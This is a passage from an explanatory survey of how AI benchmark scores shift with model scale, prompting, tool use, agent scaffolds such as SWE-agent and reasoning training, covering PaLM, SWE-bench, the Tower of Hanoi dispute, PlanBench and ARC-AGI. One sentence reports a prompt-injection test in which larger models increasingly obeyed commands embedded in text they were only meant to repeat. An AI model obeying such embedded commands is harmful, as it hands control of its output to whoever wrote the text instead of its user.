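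On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a contest with cash prizes for finding such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The tasks are easy for people, and human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in each task they sampled. In Redefine, for example, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In Memo Trap, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models have learned the usual meanings and famous phrases more thoroughly, and tended to use those instead.

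Another explanation is that some tasks contain an easier task that looks similar. A small model can do neither and guesses. A medium-sized model does the easy task instead, so it gets the real one wrong more often than it would by guessing. If a large enough model can do the real task, accuracy will fall and then rise again as models get larger, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved steadily on one and kept getting worse on four. The clearest reversal was on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking after showing examples in which the good bets happened to pay off. PaLM's score fell from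 46.7% with 1 billion parameters to 20.0% with 8 billion, then rose to 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion.

Those reversals came from larger models. For the four tasks where performance was still getting worse as models grew, the researchers added one solved example to the prompt without changing the models. All four curves became flat or U-shaped. The table gives PaLM's scores on three of these tasks. Into the Unknown tests whether a model can identify which of two facts would help answer a question, and Pattern Matching Suppression tests whether it can end a repeating sequence unexpectedly.

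| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | No example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine | One example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Into the Unknown | No example | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Into the Unknown | One example | 49.3% | 50.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% |
| Into the Unknown | One example with steps | 47.4% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 83.4% |
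| Pattern Matching Suppression | No example | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | One example | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |

A change of slope did not always mean a good score. With one plain example, the largest PaLM was still slightly worse than chance on Into the Unknown, and it needed written steps to do well. The result for Pattern Matching Suppression depended on giving each question a different, randomly chosen example. When Wei, Kim and colleagues used the same example for every question, scores kept falling as models got larger, and the largest model scored 0.2%. Adding steps to that fixed example raised its score to 52.2%.

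Written steps could also lower scores. On a task about rounding to significant figures, the largest PaLM scored 72.8% with a fixed example and 32.5% when the example included steps.

Not every downward trend reversed in later models. PaLM's score on Memo Trap had risen slightly at the largest size, but GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model, according to McKenzie and colleagues. On their Prompt Injection task, where a model must repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it, performance first improved with size and then declined as models became better at following instructions, including the commands they were meant to ignore. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from model size to reasoning effort, presenting tasks on which models become less accurate when they use more computation to answer.

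## Tool and scaffold experiments on unchanged models

With prompting alone, a model has to do all the work in text. Tools let it pass part of the work to other software. A scaffold controls when the model is called, what it is shown and what happens to its output. Prompts, tools and scaffolds all leave the model's weights unchanged, but a scaffold can raise scores by bringing out an ability the model already had, adding its designers' knowledge of the task, or using more computation.

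### Letting Python do the sums

The simplest case is giving a model a tool that does its arithmetic. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had code-davinci-002 answer word problems by writing short Python programs, which they then ran. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the model must find how much she has left. Its program stores the three numbers under names such as "bagel_cost" and writes out the multiplication and subtraction for Python to compute. Where earlier work had published worked examples for the prompt, Gao and colleagues rewrote them as code and reused them.

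They also made a harder version of GSM8K, called GSM-Hard. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so they replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. The table gives code-davinci-002's scores on both versions and on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Task | Direct answer | Written steps | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
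| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects in a list | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Repeating words to instructions | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

Using the program instead of written steps raised the model's score by 6 points on GSM8K and by 38 points on GSM-Hard, where it had scored 23.1% with written steps. Gao and colleagues compared the model's written solutions to 25 questions with small and with large numbers, and in 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical. The model had mostly understood the harder questions but got the arithmetic wrong. A reader who saw only the 23.1% score could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve such problems.

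The gain depends on Python running the program, not just on the code format. When the model had to both write the program and work out its result, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K, far below its score with ordinary written steps. Knowledge of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation, since most of the examples in the prompt were old. Running a five-line program also takes almost no computation. The 61.2% score measures the model and Python together.

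Gains from different techniques don't simply add up. With a majority vote over 40 answers, programs scored 80.4% on GSM8K and written steps 78.0%, so voting had already removed many of the errors that Python prevents. The tool also helps only if the model can use it. text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, did worse with programs than with written steps, while its successor text-davinci-002 did better with them, so testing only the older model would have suggested that the technique didn't work.

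### How a scaffold repairs a bug

Gao and colleagues ran Python once, after the model had finished. An agent scaffold instead works in a loop, so the model can see the result of each action before choosing the next. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built such a scaffold for SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems reported by users of 12 Python software projects. A repair counts only if the problem's tests pass afterwards.

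One of their examples concerns a 3,093-line file in a mathematics library, where the code needs an extra check that all the powers in an equation are the same. A typical run on a task like this goes as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a short manual of commands and usually an example of a finished repair.
2. The model writes a brief thought and one command. The first command usually searches for the faulty code or creates a small script to reproduce the bug.
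3. The scaffold runs the command and puts the output into the model's next input. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the model gets a request to narrow it instead of the list.
4. The model opens the file and sees 100 numbered lines at a time.
5. It sends an edit, in this example a replacement for lines 404 to 407. A syntax checker inspects the edit, and if the new code is malformed, the scaffold discards it and returns the error.
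6. The model runs its script, reads the result and edits again. To save space, the scaffold cuts every output older than the last five to a single line.
7. The model submits its repair. If the run has used up its budget of $4, the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

The scaffold in this loop runs commands, limits how much text comes back and blocks one common kind of mistake. The loop includes no instructions for fixing the bug.

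### From 1.31% to 12.47%

Before SWE-agent, the usual method on SWE-bench was retrieval, in which a keyword search picked the files that best matched the bug report and the model wrote a repair in one go, without running any code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way and 12.47% with SWE-agent. Claude 3 Opus went from 3.79% to 10.46%. Claude's score was almost three times GPT-4 Turbo's with retrieval, but GPT-4 Turbo was ahead with SWE-agent, so a ranking of models under one scaffold may not hold under another. Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent on GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal.

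The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of the problems in a loop with only an ordinary Linux command line. This separates the effect of the loop from the effect of the special commands.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one repair | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a plain command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

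Just over half of the 15-point gain came with the plain loop, which cost 11 times as much as retrieval. The extra spending could explain part of the loop's share. A fair comparison would give retrieval about 11 attempts per problem and some way to choose among them. The remaining 7 points are harder to attribute to spending, because SWE-agent cost only 14% more than the plain loop.

Yang and colleagues then changed SWE-agent one part at a time. Without the editing command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%, and without the syntax checker, it fell to 15.0%. Showing the model 30 lines of a file at a time gave 14.3%, and showing the whole file gave 12.7%. A search tool that displayed matches one by one, much as human programmers see them, gave 12.0%, worse than the 15.7% with no special search tool. The model tended to step through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its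 context window. With 300 problems, a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but the larger drops probably are not.

These design choices are small, but a team that happened to pick the one-by-one search tool could have reported 12% in good faith as GPT-4 Turbo's capability.

The team also suspected that a larger budget would not help much. Successful runs finished early, at a median of 12 steps and $1.21, and 93% of them finished before using up the budget. This scaffold's elicitation curve, its score plotted against budget, was therefore nearly flat. Yet moving from a plain command line to SWE-agent had raised the score by more than half at nearly the same cost, so the flat curve was little evidence for or against further gains from a redesign. When Yang and colleagues had another model sort the failed repairs on the 300 problems, about half had code that was wrong or too narrow,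 which suggests a limit in GPT-4 Turbo more than in the tools. Another 23% had got stuck in a series of failed edits.

SWE-agent may contain some knowledge of the benchmark, because its designers tuned it on SWE-bench problems, though these came from a separate development set. The best evidence that the tuning was not too narrow comes from HumanEvalFix, a test of repairing short programs. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of the Python problems and about as many in JavaScript and Java, compared with 47% to 50% for GPT-4 without it. The GPT-4 figures come from other researchers and an older version of the model, and these differences may explain part of the gap.

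### Two scores for one model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap that is larger in percentage points and harder to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues built the simple scaffold and gave it a reasonable limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. But it made only one attempt and used no prompts written for the benchmark. They say the leading scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more computation, and often include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again.

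Whether such prompts count as benchmark knowledge is partly a matter of judgment. They follow the stages a programmer would go through with almost any bug, so they should also help with repairs outside the benchmark, though not with other kinds of tasks. Without runs that add the prompts, the tools and the extra attempts separately, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 29-point gap. The gap does show how much two honest assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability at the same task can differ.

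### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported what looked like a hard limit on reasoning models. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles. The models had to write out the full list of moves in one response, without tools. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 20 need over a million.

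Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks and began to fail at 8. On every puzzle, the accuracy of all the reasoning models declined as the puzzle grew and then collapsed to around zero. Close to the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most of their 64,000-token budget was unused. On the hardest puzzles, both the reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts failed at every level of computation tested, so a plot of score against computation would have been flat near zero. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

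*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely with Claude Opus, was the best-known reply. Its first objection was that solutions to the largest puzzles exceeded the 64,000-token limit. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits, but the one for 13 takes 82,000 and doesn't. Models were therefore certain to fail on the largest puzzles regardless of their reasoning ability, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks.

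But the collapse came much earlier. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing a replication in which one wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move. They found that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

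Lawsen's second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study scored the models' answers to these cases as failures. The revised version stops at five pairs. However, most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, so the impossible cases added to the failure count but did not cause the collapse.

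His third objection was about tools. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000. He ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning, much as a student who uses software to integrate a function hasn't shown that they can integrate. One of their experiments also counts against Lawsen's view. When they put the algorithm into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. At least part of the models' trouble was therefore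 in carrying out many steps without a mistake.

A small error rate per move can explain much of a collapse on longer puzzles. A model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time has a 73% chance of completing 31 moves in a row, an 8% chance of completing 255, and almost no chance of completing 1,023. The actual results were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Still, catching errors as they occur might help, and neither side had tried it.

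### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and built a scaffold that works as follows:

- Each call to the model makes a single move. The model sees the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and writes the next move and the new position.
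- The scaffold throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model was often confused when it wrote such answers.
- It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position to the next call.

The mathematics of the vote explains why this works. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors fall on one wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

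1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is that per-move chance raised to the power of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of about one in 1,000 moves for short answers. At that rate, a model has practically no chance of making a million correct moves if the required lead, k, is 1, which means it answers once per move. The chance rises to 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

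The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. One move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the method would fail on any move where the model is wrong more often than right, and more votes would only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

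The designers supplied the whole strategy. The prompt for every move contains a complete procedure: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The designers also split the task into single moves, chose the size of the lead and wrote the code that passes each position on. The model had to find the smallest disk, identify the legal moves and copy out the new position correctly, which an ordinary program could do in a few lines.

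Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions over a very long task, not whether they can devise the instructions. They also note that models asked for a strategy most often suggest the one they supplied. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a limit on the number of steps a scaffolded model can execute, but it isn't evidence about planning. The supplied strategy probably didn't make the difference, since the Apple group also gave its models an algorithm in one experiment and they got no further with it. The splitting into single moves and the voting were new, though the two groups also used different models. When each move was handled separately, the error rate hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, which fits the idea that the long response itself had been causing errors. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same one-move split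 as a baseline for both Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, on the reasoning that a model that never sees the earlier steps can't build on mistakes in them.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model split up the task. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into simpler parts, then voted on the proposals and on the partial results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, better than a single call in both cases. Multiplication also has a well-known method, so this is a modest step towards tasks where nobody can tell the model how to proceed.

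### Putting a scaffold's gain into training compute

The compute-equivalent gain defined by Davidson and colleagues seems to offer a common scale for all these results. It compares the training compute of a smaller model that uses a technique with that of a larger model that does equally well without it. PaLM's results on GSM8K give a rough estimate for worked steps. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with them, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without them. If both trained on the same amount of text, the larger model took about nine times the compute and still did worse, so the gain was more than 9. That is in line with most of the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

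For agent scaffolds, there is often no comparison that would show how much extra training would produce the same gain. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of SWE-bench with SWE-agent, while the best retrieval score that Yang and colleagues list for any model is 3.79%. These scores don't show how much more training a model would have needed to reach 12.47% in a single attempt without running code. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the training compute for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude secret. The most one can conclude is that the scaffold had a larger effect than whatever differences in compute there were among the models tested with retrieval.

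A scale based on training compute also leaves out the resources needed to use a technique. Using Python to solve a word problem took almost no extra resources. SWE-agent cost about 13 times as much per solved problem as retrieval did. Solving the 20-disk puzzle took no extra training, but requiring a three-vote lead on each move meant making at least three million model calls.

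## Reasoning training on tasks that had stayed hard

Reasoning training, unlike prompting and scaffolding, changes a model's weights. It trains the model to write out long reasoning and check it without a special prompt. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By the end of that year, reasoning models had made large gains on PlanBench and ARC-AGI-1, two benchmarks on which ordinary language models had made little progress for years.

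### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate, only a short template asking for the reasoning first and the answer second. Each training step then went as follows:

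1. The model gets 32 questions, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and writes 16 solutions to each, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A program checks every solution. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is a separate reward for following the template.
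3. The program compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same question.
4. The training process adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

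Leaving the template reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes are reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

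The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although nothing in the reward favoured long answers. The model increasingly checked its work and tried second approaches. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the first line.

The team tracked progress on the 2024 AIME exams, a competition for strong American high-school students. The score with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after 10,400 steps. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

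One jump in the training curve came from raising the limit on solution length. Guo and colleagues capped solutions at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps. When they doubled the cap, both the score and the average length rose sharply. A ceiling estimated from the earlier steps would have partly reflected the length limit.

The base model, which started at 15.6%, had already been trained on text that contained reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

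The gains were also uneven. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished sister model, was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model at software engineering. Tests for software repairs take a long time to run, so the team had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Putting solved examples in the prompt, which had greatly helped the models of 2022, consistently lowered R1's scores, so an evaluator who kept using that method would have underestimated the model.

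### Planning with disguised blocks

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University released in 2022. Its best-known part, Blocksworld, asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems by replacing the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones. The disguise makes the problems no harder for a program that plans by logic, but it should make them harder for a model that relies on familiar text about stacking blocks.

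Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten ordinary models with o1-preview about a week after its release. They made a third version of the test, replacing the words with random strings, in case o1 had seen the published disguised version in training.

| Problems | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
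| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

Scores on Mystery Blocksworld had stayed near zero since the benchmark's release, through several generations of larger and more expensive models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain version, solved 5 of the 600 disguised problems without an example and 21 with one. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given the key for translating the disguise back into blocks. Of o1's three results, the one on random strings is the most convincing, because the researchers had only just generated the strings.

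The 62.6% on plain Blocksworld was less clearly a limit. In earlier work, an ordinary model in a loop with a program that checked each plan had reached 82% on a subset of the problems, so a scaffold could already have closed part of the gap. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up on o1, found that the same kind of loop also improved o1's results.

Before o1, the PlanBench group had argued that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training text and are unlikely to plan reliably. They kept that view of ordinary models and put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models". But they also thought o1 was probably a modified GPT-4o with reinforcement learning added. If so, the limit they had measured came from how companies trained and prompted language models up to 2024, and a model with a similar design could get past it.

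o1-preview had clear limits of its own. On 110 undisguised problems that needed between 20 and 40 moves, it solved 23.6%, mostly the shorter ones. Given problems with no solution, it recognised 27% of them and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. It also cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A conventional planning program solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Those are good reasons not to use o1 for stacking blocks, but they don't rescue the earlier plateau as a forecast.

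### ARC-AGI-1 from 0% to 87.5%

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new from very few examples. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and draw the result of applying it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule and requires only what small children know about objects, shapes and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

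Language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3. (ARC Prize is the foundation that maintains the benchmark and runs a yearly contest on it.)

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 5% | not given |
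| GPT-4o, 2,048 programs per task | 43% | not given |
| Test-time training, contest winner of 2024 | 53.5% | not given |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates based on the price of a later OpenAI product, since the company never sold the preview. People charge about $5 per task. Using 172 times as much computation raised o3's score by 12 points, so the gains from extra computation were already diminishing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a later interactive version of the test, describes the same pattern in reasoning models generally, with each model's score levelling off as it thinks longer.

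The contest winner's 53.5% comes from a separate set of private tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with o3's scores. Still, that result and the 43% show that o3 was not the first system to get well past 5%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* adds that a brute-force search without AI can solve at least half of the tasks, though beating the benchmark that way would take over 100 million programs per task. Greenblatt used far fewer, so GPT-4o was evidently proposing good candidates, even though it had solved very few tasks when it had to answer directly.

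The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, used test-time training, which further trains the network during the test itself. For each task, the system takes the example pairs, usually adds variations such as rotated grids or swapped colours, and trains briefly on them before answering. This suits ARC-AGI because each task has its own rule and comes with correct examples, but it would be harder to use on a question without examples.

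Later entries suggest that model size was never the main obstacle. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's paper prize in 2025, has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which shows that the puzzles needed a suitable method more than a large network. It can only solve puzzles of this kind, however, whereas o3 showed that a general language model could acquire such a method.

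How much of o3's jump came from reasoning training is still uncertain. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training. The public tasks exist to teach the format, so using them was within the rules, but it makes o3's score harder to compare with GPT-4o's. ARC Prize could only guess at how o3 worked. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview.

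### The slowdown reports of November 2024

A month before the o3 result, several news organisations reported that AI progress was slowing. *The Information* wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The reports relied heavily on unnamed employees, and the companies did not publish the underlying scores.

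ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) says that, as late as the summer of 2024, the dominant industry view was that larger pretraining runs would lead to human-level AI. Press coverage of o3 that December, such as *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, still described an industry adjusting to slower progress than in 2023.

The reports have held up fairly well as statements about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. That choice would make sense if an extra dollar spent on reinforcement learning improved a model more than one spent on pretraining. It doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute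 again. Without the companies' internal results, outsiders can't tell a real plateau from gains too small to justify their cost.

The forecast that progress in AI generally was slowing proved wrong within weeks. Some of the journalists had seen this possibility, and the Reuters article was largely about the search for other methods, including the one used for o1. Readers had less reason than usual to mistake a plateau in one technique for a plateau in the field, because o1-preview had been on sale for two months and the PlanBench scores were public.

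### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of attribution

Before o3's result, ARC Prize had already been preparing ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. At least two members of the public had solved each task, and the average test-taker scored 60%. Chollet guessed that o3 might score under 30% on it. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on both sets at very little cost, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

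| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | about $31 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | above 90% | negligible |

Only two of these steps have a reasonably clear cause. NVARC's code is public, and its team used test-time training and many artificial practice tasks. The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro into a scaffold that repeatedly proposes, checks and revises a solution. Since the model was the same, the 23 extra points came from the scaffold and from spending 38 times as much. Poetiq later reported 75% with GPT-5.2, again without special training of the model (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty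 of relentless AI optimization*), but that result was not on ARC Prize's official tasks.

For the rest, several things changed together. Between o3 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have used more reinforcement learning, better pretraining, longer reasoning, or practice on ARC-like puzzles. It could also have built a loop like Poetiq's into the service. ARC Prize (2025) expected companies to do this, which would make a gain from the scaffold look to outsiders like a gain from the model. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model with and without each one, and only OpenAI has the weights, data and computers to do that.

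Some of the improvement may have come from training on ARC data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that this was probably helping, by an unknown amount. The official tasks are private, so the model can't have simply memorised the answers. But if the public and private tasks are similar enough, practising on the public ones can raise the score without a matching rise in the ability to learn new things. The 3% plateau was certainly not a limit on what AI systems could score, but it is less certain how far it was a limit on the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

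### What the gain is worth, and who pays for it

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) tried to measure the benefit of reasoning training with a single figure, the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10, though the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute.

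The estimate is rough because it depends on a fitted curve, few data points and guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also covers mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check automatically. Reasoning models were no better than their ordinary counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at, including ones for guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction.

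Reasoning models also write much more, which makes it harder to tell how much of their improvement comes from training. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought this gave training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with thinking turned off. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he plotted scores against tokens used to estimate how well Claude 3.7 would have done with only as many tokens as Claude 3.5. He credited the gain at that token count to training and the rest to inference, the computation a model uses when it answers.

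| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The distinction matters because a company pays for training once but for inference on every question. On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases in training at first because they started from a very small base, but he expects the increases to become impractical soon. Future gains would then depend mostly on ever longer and more expensive answers.

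Ord's split accounts well for the compute used, but less well for what caused the improvement. As he says, the training taught the model to make use of such long reasoning. An ordinary model writing 30 times as much would not have gained the same 28 points, so that part of the gain needed both the training and the longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes that the extra cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's. That rate of decline is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times per year.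 Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

It is also sceptical of the 10,000 figure, which rests mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts had only a few data points, and the company had little reason then to make its reinforcement learning efficient.

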